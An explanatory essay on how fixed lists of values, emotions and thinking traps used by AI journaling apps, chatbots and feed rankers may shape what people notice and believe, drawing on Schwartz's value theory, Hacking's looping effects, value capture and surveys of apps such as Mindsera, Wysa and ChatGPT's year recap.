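# How Fixed Lists of Values in AI Tools May Shape What People Notice and Believe

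## How software sorts personal writing into a fixed list of values

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting things, like the genres in a bookshop or the diagnoses in a medical manual. Journaling apps, chatbots and recommender systems now apply taxonomies to what people write about their own lives. A language model (software trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) labels an entry with the values, emotions, thinking errors or personality traits it appears to express. The software can then use those labels to choose the next question or article to show the writer. Research tools of this kind have multiplied quickly. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of language-model tools that help people track and reflect on their feelings, 38 of which had appeared since the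 start of 2025.

A fixed taxonomy is a list of categories chosen before anyone writes, and every piece of writing has to go into them. In open labelling, a person or a model describes each piece of writing in words chosen for that piece. For the entry "Sat in the garden with my brother, neither of us said much", a model with a fixed list of values might return "caring", while open labelling might produce "comfortable silence with a brother". The open description keeps more of the entry, but designers like fixed labels because they can be counted and compared across weeks or people.

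Many tools combine free wording with a fixed list. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a chatbot for about a month. A model then pulled out topics in free wording, such as "work life balance", but a later stage scored the same chats on 19 preset values, and participants saw the scores as a chart. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) describes an emotion-reporting system whose chatbot mode is intended for feelings that are hard to put into words, but users still pick from an emotion list before the conversation starts.

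A taxonomy is value-laden when the choice or wording of its categories already implies what is good, healthy or important. The choice of categories matters because if a person cares about something that has no category, an off-list value, the software must either file it under a similar category or ignore it. Names matter too. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people re-rank their own Twitter feeds by values, and replaced some of the psychological terms with plainer ones. "Self-enhancement", a group that covers achievement, power, wealth and reputation, became "Personal Growth", and "Conservation" became "Stability". People might be more willing to choose "Personal Growth" than "Self-enhancement".

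A list can also treat some entries as falling short. In *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), a model scores journal entries from a wellness study on three scales. One of them, planning, gives a 1 for "awareness only" and a 3 for a concrete plan. This makes sense if the journal is meant to change a habit, but someone writing about a death in the family would get the lowest planning score for an entry with nothing wrong with it.

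### From an entry to the next suggestion

The software sends a person's writing to a model, along with an instruction that lists the categories and their definitions. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one such instruction. It defines 19 values in about a line each and has the model rate a social media post on every value from 0 (absent) to 6 (strong). A label is the category that a system attaches to one piece of writing, and here the rating gives the strength of each label.

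Small differences in these instructions can change how a post is scored. Epstein and colleagues told the model that a post can reflect a value by supporting it or by opposing it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave a 0 to any post that contradicts the value. A bitter complaint about ambition could therefore score high on achievement under the first rule and 0 under the second. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the researchers rewrote the definitions after comparing the model's labels with those of human annotators. Under the new wording, advice counts as self-direction only if it stresses independence or personal judgment, and merely making a choice is not enough. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which rates chatbot replies, the model is told not to count the name of a value as evidence for it. This is a sensible guard against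 chatbots that merely mention a value, but applied to a diary, it would discount the sentence "security matters a lot to me", which is direct evidence of what the writer values.

The system then combines many labels into a profile, a running summary of the person. The simplest method is to average the scores. Yun and colleagues instead had the model answer a values questionnaire on the participant's behalf, using the chats as evidence. Either way, the profile depends on what people happen to write about. Someone who journals mainly after bad days at work will collect labels about work, regardless of what matters most to them. The model will also get some labels wrong.

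The profile can now select what comes next. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the arithmetic for a social media feed, and it would work just as well for journal prompts or articles. Each item has a score v for every value, from 0 to 6. Each user has a weight w for every value, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

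The software then shows the highest-scoring items first. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for every other value gets 6 points for a user whose weight on caring is 1, and −6 for a user whose weight is −1. In these experiments, the weights came from a questionnaire or from sliders that users moved. A journaling app could take the weights from the writer's profile, and the writer might never see them.

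The person then reads the suggestion and writes again. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the behaviour it next takes as input. If an app asks people how they look after their families, they will write about that, and the model will label the answer "caring". Their profiles will then show caring more strongly even though they have not changed, and these small shifts could grow over many rounds.

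### The Schwartz values

The list of 19 values in these studies comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Schwartz argued that values meet three requirements of every society: bodily needs, coordination with others and the survival of the group. From these requirements, Schwartz derived ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence means care for people one is close to, and universalism extends that concern to all people and to nature.

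Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence, for instance, because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. One axis of the circle contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence. To test the theory, Schwartz and collaborators had 25,863 people in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students, rate 56 specific values such as "wealth" or "forgiving". For each of 97 samples, Schwartz drew a map that placed values close together if people rated them in similar ways, then checked whether the map divided into the regions the theory predicted.

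The two axes appeared in 96 and 94 of the 97 samples, but the borders between the ten values were less consistent. All ten formed separate regions in only 29% of samples, and more often two neighbouring values merged. Schwartz had expected this, writing in a 1992 chapter that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) quotes that line and divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, for example by splitting self-direction into thought and action and making humility a value of its own. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) tells researchers to use as many or as few categories as suits their purpose. When an app shows its user a single word, that word depends on where the borders were drawn, and the user has no way of knowing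 that they could have been drawn elsewhere.

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) is the usual measure of the 19 values. It has 57 items, three for each value, and most people finish it in four to eight minutes. Each item describes an imaginary person in one sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much this person is like them, so they don't have to name their own values in the abstract. Researchers usually look at how each value ranks against the person's other values, since most decisions involve a trade-off. The European Social Survey began using a new scale adapted to the 19-value version in its 2025–26 round, according to *Revision and cross-cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale for self-completion modes*.

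Spirituality is the best-known value missing from the list. Schwartz considered it as an eleventh value, covering a spiritual life, meaning in life and inner harmony, and included items for it in the survey. Schwartz left it out because it was doubtful whether spirituality follows from the three universal requirements, and because it formed a region of its own in only 42% of samples, even after Schwartz relaxed the test to require only three of its five items. Conformity, the weakest of the ten values on this measure, formed its own region in 60% of samples, and in the rest it merged with a neighbour that the theory predicted.

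That is a good reason to leave spirituality off a list for comparing cultures, but a much weaker reason to leave it off a list for describing one person, who may well live in a place where it is a distinct value. The original scheme also put "a spiritual life" and "meaning in life" under benevolence, so software that followed it would tend to read a search for meaning as kindness to friends and family. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, accepts that no test can prove the list complete, but points out that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing and found no further basic value.

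### Moral foundations and thinking traps

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory in the 2000s to explain why cultures and political camps disagree about morality. It lists the concerns behind people's judgments of right and wrong. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite such as harm or betrayal; liberty is a later candidate. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention the theory as another list their ranking method could use. It is narrower than Schwartz's list and has no separate categories for curiosity, pleasure or ambition, so a model using it would have to leave them out or treat them as moral concerns.

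Thinking traps are patterns of thought that cognitive therapists classify as errors. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described several in the 1960s while treating depression, and David Burns popularized a list of ten in his 1980 book *Feeling Good*. Common examples are catastrophizing (expecting the worst), all-or-nothing thinking, mind reading, fortune telling and "should" statements. Patients and therapists use the list to identify distressing thoughts and test them against the evidence. Every category on the list is an error, so the best result a piece of writing can get is no label.

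### One entry, three lists

Suppose someone writes, "I turned down the promotion to keep Sunday evenings for my father." The labels and suggestions below are invented but closely follow the definitions.

Using the Schwartz values, a model would probably rate caring high, since the definition that Epstein and colleagues use includes responding to the needs of family. Tradition might get a middling score if the Sunday evenings are a family custom. Conformity could also apply, because Schwartz's original survey lists "honoring parents and elders" under it. For Schwartz, the motive for benevolence comes from within, while the motive for conformity is to avoid trouble for oneself. The entry doesn't show whether the writer keeps Sundays free out of love or to avoid a sister's disapproval, so choosing between the labels is a guess. Human readers also disagree about such cases. When Epstein and colleagues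 showed people a post about a football player thanking a fourth-grade teacher, one reader saw caring and dependability and another saw achievement.

Suppose the model picks caring and tradition, and the app gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. In their illustration, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give values on the opposite side of the circle a weight of −1, so achievement gets −1 here. An essay on looking after ageing parents (caring 6) then scores 6, a piece on family rituals (tradition 5, caring 2) scores 4.5, and a guide to negotiating a better job (achievement 6) scores −6. The app therefore suggests the essay on parents next. Yet the writer may have badly wanted that promotion. Giving something up is a sacrifice only if it was worth having, and the calculation discards this part of the entry.

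A model that sorts by moral foundations would treat the same sentence as being about duty. It might label the sentence care and loyalty, and perhaps authority because the other person is a parent. The app could then ask, "When have your obligations to your family clashed with what you owed to other people?" The question is reasonable, but it assumes the choice was a moral one, and the writer may simply enjoy the evenings.

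A list of thinking traps could produce a different reading. A model that applies labels sparingly might find no error. One that applies them more readily could find all-or-nothing thinking (the job or my father) or fortune telling (how do you know the job would have taken your Sundays?), and the app would suggest writing down the evidence for and against. That exercise calls the decision itself into question. This could be useful if the new employer would have agreed to free Sundays and the writer never asked. But a writer who was at peace with the choice that morning might be less so a few hours later.

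### Four possible effects

If the writer keeps using one of these apps for a year, four things could change. After many questions about family, they may notice moments of care but not record a good day at work. They may also describe themselves differently, saying "I'm a family-first person" where they used to just tell the story about the promotion. Their beliefs or values could shift too. They could come to think ambition is selfish, or turn down the next offer more readily because a career matters less to them. Finally, the material that reaches them could change, with more essays about parents and fewer about work.

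People can adopt a new word to describe themselves without changing how they live. Yun and colleagues also separate values (what someone holds important) from beliefs (what someone takes to be true) and preferences (what someone picks over something else), and an app could change one of these without changing the others. Each effect needs its own measurement: what people write about or remember, the words they use to describe themselves, their answers and decisions before and after using the app, and the software's record of what it showed them.

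The easiest effect to establish is a change in the material people see, because it requires no change in the people themselves. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked 188 feeds by their users' chosen values, the average correlation between the new order and the platform's own was just 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Value labels can clearly affect what people see first. It is much harder to show whether they also change what people notice, how they describe themselves or what they care about.

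## Philosophical and historical arguments that categories change the people they describe

Doctors, census officials and schools sorted people into categories long before software did, and philosophers have argued for decades about what the sorting does to people. Some think it changes them, or hides whatever has no category. Others reply that people need categories to understand themselves, so a well-chosen word can relieve someone's confusion. Few of these arguments concern private writing, so each needs checking against the case of a person whose journal a model labels for months.

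### Making up people

The philosopher Ian Hacking made the best-known argument in the essay *Making Up People* (1986). It starts from an idea of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that people do things intentionally only under certain descriptions. The writer who turned down a promotion meant to keep Sunday evenings for a parent. The same decision may have let down a manager, but the writer didn't make it for that purpose. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, reconstructs Hacking's reasoning in three steps:

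1. Every intentional action is intentional under some description.
2. What people do intentionally makes them the kind of people they are.
3. So new descriptions make new intentional actions possible, and with them new kinds of person.

In a 1995 essay, *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds*, Hacking added a path back from the people to the category. In a looping effect, people change in response to how others classify them, and the category then changes too. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

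1. People are aware of how others classify them, and they respond to it.
2. Classifications therefore change how people feel and behave.
3. Experts then have to revise the classifications to fit the changed people.
4. So categories of people are moving targets, unlike categories of atoms or rocks.

Hacking's main example is multiple personality. The lecture *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) describes how a few sensational cases appeared around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and drawing out more had become part of the therapy. Psychiatrists decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients then recovered memories of it. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting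 a set of wholly distinct personalities, and patients stopped showing them.

The symptoms followed expectations in both directions, which is good evidence that expectations shaped them. It is weaker evidence that the label did so by itself, and Hacking doesn't think it did. He lists five things that interact: the classification, the people, the institutions, the accepted knowledge and the experts. Multiple personality had clinics, annual conferences, weekend courses for therapists and hours of American daytime television. A journaling app has categories and a model in the role of the expert, but usually no therapist who spends months looking for a second personality. Patients could also meet doctors who rejected the diagnosis, such as one in Ontario who asked a patient for the name on her health insurance card and said he would treat only that person. Someone who uses an app alone may never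 hear a second opinion.

Hacking also separates two claims about multiple personality. The first is that nobody had the condition in 1955 and many people did in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis deny this because they think earlier cases went unrecognized, and sceptics deny it because they think there were never any real cases. The second claim, which both camps can accept, is that nobody in 1955 understood themselves or dealt with friends and employers as a "multiple", while people in 1985 did. Autism shows why the difference matters. Children had autism before the psychiatrist Leo Kanner described it in 1943, but adults could not live as "high-functioning autistic people" until the category existed. Values are more like autism in this respect, because the writer cared about a parent before any model returned the label "caring". The open question is whether the writer will come to understand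 their life as that of "a caring person".

### Three objections to Hacking

Cooper disputes the first step of Hacking's 1986 argument by claiming that people can have intentions without having descriptions for them. A caveman without language could bang flints together to make a fire rather than a noise, and a companion could tell which he intended by bringing wood and seeing whether he smiles. Promising and marrying are exceptions because saying certain words is part of the act. Cooper accepts that descriptions can still cause new behaviour, since nobody would think of writing a limerick in a culture that had none. But this turns Hacking's logical claim into a causal one, which needs evidence in each case.

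Cooper also distinguishes a change in a person from a change in how others see that person. A woman who loses weight because of an ideal of beauty has changed, whereas the first Miss World looks plump in old photographs only because viewers' ideas have changed. Studies of value profiles need the same distinction, since a "caring" score can rise just because the app asked more about family.

A second critic, the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, argues in *Interactive Kinds* (2010) that Hacking's idea applies more widely than Hacking allowed. His example is dogs. People identified some wolves as tamer and bred from those, which produced a new kind of animal and then a need for new categories such as "golden retriever". The wolves didn't have to know about the classification. Khalidi concludes that the loop needs neither awareness nor intention, only someone who acts on the category, though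 awareness can make it much faster. If so, a profile could affect a writer who never sees it, because the software uses the profile to pick the next question.

Khalidi also notes that people can resist a classification and may then change in the opposite direction. Someone who keeps getting the label "achievement" might take pride in it, or might be dismayed and start working less.

Tsou accepts that classifications change people but argues that the categories change in turn only if many people change in the same way. A diagnosis of depression may alter how a patient feels and behaves without altering what "depression" means. This objection matters a good deal for a fixed taxonomy, since no user's reaction will add a twentieth value to a list of 19. The full loop that Hacking described is therefore unlikely in most apps, but a smaller loop could form between a person and their profile.

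### What a list leaves out

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, focus more on what falls outside a category than on the people inside it. They start from the premise that "each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". School tests, for instance, give weight to some kinds of knowledge and make others invisible. They add that people stop noticing categories once forms, offices and software depend on them, when changing them has become slow and expensive, and that these categories still help to decide who gains and who loses. They conclude that choosing a set of categories is a moral choice, even when it looks technical. They think it is impossible to stop classifying, and they call the choice of categories dangerous rather than bad.

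Designers often add an "other" box for what doesn't fit. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, looks at what ends up there. "None of the above" can cover things that people find shameful, things nobody has discovered yet and things that have no word. In the early years of AIDS, doctors linked the disease to gay men, and cases caught from blood transfusions went unexplained for several years. Star also asks what it is like to be in the box. A teenager who was the only known case of a rare cancer in 1979 was alone, while people who know that millions of others share their situation can start a movement.

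A list of values with no "other" box loses even this trace. If an entry about prayer scores low on every value, it will look the same on a chart as a trivial entry. The writer also cannot find out whether many other users wrote about prayer that week.

The American census category "Hispanic" is a useful test because its introduction is well documented. The Census Bureau asked a 5% sample of households about Spanish origin in 1970 and asked everybody in 1980. In *Making Hispanics* (2014), the sociologist G. Cristina Mora traces how activists, officials and Spanish-language broadcasters promoted the category together. Activists wanted figures to support claims for funding, and broadcasters wanted a national audience to sell to advertisers. Until then, Mexican Americans in Texas and Puerto Ricans in New York had mostly organized separately.

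The category "Hispanic" changed statistics, marketing and politics but had less effect on how people described themselves. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2012, 51% of Hispanic adults said they most often used their family's country of origin, such as "Mexican" or "Cuban", and only 24% said "Hispanic" or "Latino". Yet people can defend a category they rarely use for themselves. Bowker and Star report that when the government moved in 1997 to let people choose more than one race, many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change because they feared the data would lose important distinctions.

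This counts against the idea that people soon adopt an authority's label as their own word. An app could still have a stronger effect, since it might label someone's writing every evening rather than once in ten years.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, and whose surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often a number. Value capture occurs when that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in some part of life. Nguyen gives the example of a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not yet reached the daily step count on their Fitbits.

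Nguyen's main argument against value capture concerns fit:

1. People's lives go better when they have adjusted their values to their own temperament and circumstances.
2. They make these adjustments by living with a value for a while and noticing whether it leaves them absorbed or bored and miserable.
3. Institutions need measures that work the same way for everyone, so individuals can't adjust them.
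4. People who let such a measure dominate their decisions therefore tend to end up with values that suit them less well.

Nguyen gives an example from his own rock climbing. Trying to move up the standard difficulty scale left him exhausted and full of dread. He enjoyed looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, but no official scale measures that.

Under this definition, someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether they feel healthier and then drops the target has not been captured. Neither has someone who takes a value from a parent or a friend and reshapes it. But capture can be hard to detect from what people say. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the measure to decide whether they are living up to them. A researcher may still profess a love of truth while judging each article by its citations. Asking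 app users to list their values before and after using the app would miss this kind of capture.

Nguyen gives several reasons why people let a crude measure override their own judgment. They tend to trust numbers more than the underlying method deserves, partly because they tend to believe what they can take in easily. Standard measures also make it easy to justify a choice to others. Clear goals are pleasant in themselves, as they are in games, because players always know what to do and how well they are doing. A precise rule is also easier to follow consistently than a vague one. Warning people about a measure's limits may not help much. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long account of how much it left out. Governments largely ignored the account and worked to raise their rank, although a higher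 rank brought no reward.

Nguyen's strongest evidence about individuals comes from a study of law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They read online discussions among applicants and found that, once a magazine began to publish rankings, most applicants chose mainly by rank. This was partly prudent, because employers look at rankings too. Nguyen thinks most applicants had come to care about rank for its own sake, but online discussions can't cleanly separate the two motives.

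A private journal removes some of these pressures, since no employer sees the profile and the writer doesn't have to justify it to anyone. It still offers the ease of a clear answer and the pleasure of a clear goal. The form of the label probably matters too. People can interpret the word "caring" for themselves, much as they can "health", but a chart that puts caring at 4.6 last month and 5.2 this month looks like a score, and someone might try to raise it. Nguyen's argument therefore applies more directly to charts and streaks than to a single word under an entry.

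Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) presents these ideas to a wider public. In an interview about it, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen recalls entering philosophy for its big questions, learning in graduate school that surveys rank the journals and departments, and becoming obsessed with moving up. Nguyen ended up doing work that felt boring and hating it. The story adds to the 2024 paper's argument by showing that even a person whose job is to examine values can be captured, and that Nguyen eventually recognized the problem by being miserable. The second point is mildly reassuring, but people using a journaling app may get a weaker signal, because writing about family every night is seldom as unpleasant as a career one hates.

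In the preprint of the 2024 paper, Nguyen also makes a proposal about scale, called value federalism. Shared, precise targets suit problems such as carbon emissions, where millions of people have to coordinate, but are much less suited to personal matters such as taste. A diary is personal in this sense, even if its list of values was designed to compare countries.

### Words that free people

In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that much of what people care about is vague until they try to say it, and that putting it into words partly forms it. His example is a person who struggles with overeating. They may see it as a degrading loss of control or as a trade-off between pleasure and health, and the struggle feels different depending on which they believe. Words can still fit well or badly, and people can come to see that a description was shallow or self-deceiving,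 so finding better words is one way to improve their values. Taylor's argument questions an assumption behind many of these worries, that people have finished values which an outside word then distorts.

If Taylor is right, researchers can't test an app by comparing its label with a value that was already fully formed in the writer's mind. The person with the entry about Sunday evenings may not have known whether it was about love, duty or dread of the new job until something prompted them to think about it. But on Taylor's view, whoever supplies the words also has more power. A label that partly forms a concern can form it badly, and writers are protected against this only if they can say "no, that isn't it" and try again.

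The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that lacking a word can itself be a harm. She reasons that people rely on shared concepts to make sense of their experience and explain it to others, but groups with little power have less say in which concepts a society develops. As a result, some of their important experiences have no name, and they can't fully understand or communicate them. Fricker concludes that this wrongs them, and calls it hermeneutical injustice.

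One of Fricker's cases is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened and gave personal reasons for leaving, and her claim failed. Women who met to plan an appeal found that they had all had similar experiences, and they settled on the name "sexual harassment". Another case is Wendy Sanford, a new mother who blamed herself for her misery. She learned about postnatal depression in a discussion at a women's group, and within 45 minutes she had stopped seeing her misery as a personal failing.

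Sanford's relief came from a category that already existed, so hers is the kind of case that best supports giving people a vocabulary. An app could similarly help a person who has never thought of their need to make their own decisions as a value. Wood's case gives less support for a fixed list, because the women needed a word that no list contained. Designers who keep only values that appear in most countries will tend to leave out the experiences that Fricker worries about most.

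Nguyen agrees that values usually start with other people. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was good in jazz, and Nguyen then developed a different taste from the friend's. The two sides therefore disagree only about whether people who receive a ready-made label go on to question and adapt it, or stop thinking once they have it.

### The rise in reported mental health problems

A current debate in psychology involves the same disagreement. Reported mental health problems among young people have risen in many countries while schools, charities and social media have encouraged people to talk about mental health. The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews (2023) proposed that these awareness efforts contribute to the rise in two ways, an idea they call the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Some people recognize a real problem they would previously have missed, as Fricker would hope. Others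 start to interpret mild or passing distress as a disorder, which may then change how they behave. A teenager who takes ordinary nerves for an anxiety disorder may avoid parties, lose practice at socializing and become more anxious, which seems to confirm the label.

Both routes produce more reports, so researchers can't use a rising national figure to tell them apart. Foulkes and Andrews presented their idea as a hypothesis and called for tests. Jesse Tse and Nick Haslam (2024) found that American adults with broader ideas of what counts as a mental disorder were more likely to have diagnosed themselves with one. That fits the hypothesis, but people who believe they have a disorder may also broaden their idea of disorder afterwards. Experiments can settle which causes which. In a randomized trial by Dasha Sandra and colleagues (2025), a workshop on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder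 led more young adults without the condition to think they had it. This supports one step of the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how much of the national rise comes from awareness, or whether mistaken labels make people worse off years later.

Value labels tend to change people less than diagnoses do. Few people would reorganize their lives around the label "security" as they might around a diagnosis, and a value label brings no treatment or sick leave. But a wrong value label is harder to correct, because no one can check whether a person "really" values security the way a clinician can check whether someone meets the criteria for an anxiety disorder.

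### What history can establish about cause

Historians can show that a category came before a change, find people who describe how the category affected them, and trace how it spread. All three kinds of evidence exist for multiple personality, which makes it hard to argue that categories never affect the people in them.

The size of the effect is hard to measure because historians cannot observe what would have happened in the 1970s with the same therapists and television programmes but without the diagnosis. Other changes also occurred at the same time. For example, the Hispanic population of the United States grew from about 9 million in 1970 to about 50 million in 2010, which would have altered politics and advertising whatever the group was called. Scholars also write books about categories that appear to have transformed people, and seldom about the many official labels that people ignored,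 so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often categories change people.

Hacking would accept some of this, because he said from the start that no two stories of "making up people" need be the same. The history suggests mechanisms worth testing in journaling apps, but it gives little evidence of how common or strong they are there.

### Predictions that separate the two sides

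Both sides expect people to pick up the words an app gives them, so it would not favour either side if users started to say "self-direction". The table lists results that would favour one side. Each result depends on comparing users with similar people who keep a journal for the same length of time without labels.

| What to measure | If fixed lists narrow people | If fixed lists give people useful words |
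|---|---|---|
| How often people write about off-list values | Less often over time | As often, or more |
| How people describe themselves in their own words | More like the list, and more like other users | More specific and more personal |
| Reaction to a label that is wrong | Many accept it, and it changes how they describe themselves | Most reject it, and only labels that fit have a lasting effect |
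| Words compared with scores | Scores have a stronger effect than the same words alone | The words do the work, and scores add little |
| Decisions that turn out badly | People keep following the profile | People revise the profile or ignore it |
| Labels that the user never sees | Writing still drifts towards the list, through the prompts | No benefit, because the user never receives the words |

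Some people may gain from a fixed list of values while others lose. Fricker's argument implies that people who had no word for something important will gain most, if the list includes one, and Bowker and Star's implies that people whose main concerns are missing from the list will lose most. A study that reports only the average could miss both effects if they cancel out. The same would happen if half of the users came to fit a label and the other half reacted against it, so researchers need to measure how far each person moves as well as the average direction.

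The designers' intentions also affect how to read a result. *The looping effects of psychological theories* classifies looping effects by whether they strengthen or weaken a theory's hold on the people it describes, and by whether anyone intended them. An app that teaches people to spot catastrophizing should lead them to catastrophize less, which would be an intended weakening. If its users instead find more thinking traps in their writing every month, they may be getting better at noticing them, or they may be learning to treat ordinary worries as thinking traps. Counting labels can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to check whether users' distress fell, and whether independent readers who don't know when each entry was written also find more thinking traps in the later ones.

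## Products that label personal writing, and what their users say

A fixed list may narrow what people notice or give them useful words. The effect probably depends on details that vary by product, such as whether users see the label and how easily they can reject it. Companies publish little about their lists, so much of what outsiders know comes from researchers who tried the apps themselves or persuaded users to donate their data.

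### Six apps compared

*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six apps that people use to write or talk about their lives. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and Wellesley College, read each app's documentation and marketing, used the app, and noted which decisions it leaves to the user. They treated Day One, which adds the least AI, as the baseline for user freedom.

| App | How people use it | What the software adds |
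|---|---|---|
| Day One | Free writing, with themed templates | Reminders and a calendar that encourages daily streaks |
| Mindsera | Free writing, with prompts at set stages | Summaries, moods as percentages, and analyses of recurring topics, emotional states and personality |
| Rosebud | Free writing, with optional prompts | An overview after each entry, and later prompts based on past entries |
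| Youper | Multiple-choice answers | A dashboard of emotional trends |
| Wysa | Structured chat | Set exercises, with each session kept separate |
| Replika | Open chat | Replies that adapt to the user's mood, personality traits and earlier chats |

Mindsera's mood readouts attach a number to each label, as in the study's example of "25% stress and 75% frustration". The two figures add up to 100%, which presents the feelings as shares of a whole. Someone who is extremely stressed and frustrated could get the same readout as someone who is mildly both, and a third feeling could appear only if the other two percentages shrank. It is also unclear whether the 75% measures the strength of the frustration, the share of the entry that expresses it, or the model's confidence in the label. Kim and colleagues found that neither Mindsera nor Rosebud shows users how it interprets their entries.

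Mindsera and Rosebud present their overviews as soon as a person finishes writing, so the writer may see the software's interpretation of an entry before rereading it. A category can also determine what the software does next. When a user mentions ongoing stress, Wysa sends them to a gratitude list by default. That might lift their mood, but it also moves the conversation away from whatever is causing the stress.

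Apple's Health app avoids some of these problems by having people label their own moods. Since 2023, users have been able to log a mood by moving a slider from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant" and then choosing from a few dozen words such as "calm", "drained" or "jealous". They can also choose possible causes from a second list, including family, work and money, and add a note. The user picks the word, so no model can mislabel the entry. However, the list lacks "homesick" and "nostalgic", and the single slider makes it hard to record mixed feelings, such as sadness and comfort after a funeral.

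### What 20 users wanted

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people, aged 24 to 54, who had used at least one of the six apps. Sixteen wanted to start their reflection themselves always or most of the time, and the other four wanted an equal balance with the AI. Thirteen disagreed that an entry would still reflect their own thoughts after an AI had rephrased it. But only one preferred to interpret everything alone. Another would rely heavily on the AI, and the other 18 were willing to weigh its view or would often reflect on it.

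Participants then rated two kinds of AI help. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded an entry with prompts or interpretations, and the other five found it moderately helpful. Only ten found it very helpful when AI condensed an entry into a summary or tags. Five found it moderately helpful, four were neutral and one found it very unhelpful.

The researchers read this as support for tools that leave meaning open. But they counted interpretations as "expanding", and an interpretation can settle the meaning of an entry as firmly as a tag can. The gap between 15 and 10 is also small for a group this size, and chance could explain it. The most favourable case for the researchers' reading is that five people found only the expansion very helpful and nobody found only the condensing very helpful. Even then, five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. Half of the group did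 find summaries and tags very helpful.

Asked what should happen when an AI misreads an entry, 11 people wanted an easy way to correct it, and six wanted an apology and the choice of whether to update it. Only two wanted the AI never to label their entries. Most seem to accept labels as long as they can change them. With a fixed list, however, a user could replace "achievement" with "caring" but could not enter a value outside the list unless the designers had allowed for it.

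People also wanted more structure when they felt sad or anxious and more freedom when they felt joyful or inspired. That is understandable, but software that followed this preference would interpret more when users felt sad or anxious, which may be when they are least inclined to argue with it.

These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently in the app. Someone who wants the final say over every entry might still accept each label without reading it. The survey did not collect usage records, which would show how often people change a label.

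### ChatGPT's archetypes

Many people who would never install a journaling app talk to ChatGPT about their lives. In December 2025, OpenAI released an optional recap of each user's year. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes it as highlighting "high-level themes" from their conversations. It was available in a few countries to people who had used ChatGPT enough and had its memory settings on. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* (2025), the recap also gave each user an archetype based on their usage and awards such as "Creative Debugger".

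OpenAI's help page does not list the archetypes, the one-word labels that summarize a user's year of conversations. A blog post, *Ask Anything*, gives a partial list, which its writer compiled from friends' results and Reddit. By its rough figures, Navigator was the most common at 23% of users, followed by Producer (20%), Engineer (19%) and Operator (13%). The rarer ones were Tinkerer, Architect, Strategist, Pathfinder and Scholar. Each archetype combined three dimensions, which were whether the person explores or specializes, whether they mainly learn, plan or do, and whether the result is practical or conceptual. Those dimensions allow 12 combinations, so the nine names may not be the full set.

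The names on the list carry positive judgments, and the blog's writer, who was labeled a Strategist, remarks that they all sound equally flattering. None of them describes someone who used ChatGPT to put off a decision, or for company late at night. The archetypes also describe how people use a product, which is much narrower than what they are like. Yet one reader commented that they had "read and absorbed this year's summary of 'who I am'". The reader planned to ask ChatGPT the following year about trends in their psyche, and found the idea frightening and fascinating. One comment can't show how common this reaction is, but it does show that someone can take a label for their habits as a description of who they are.

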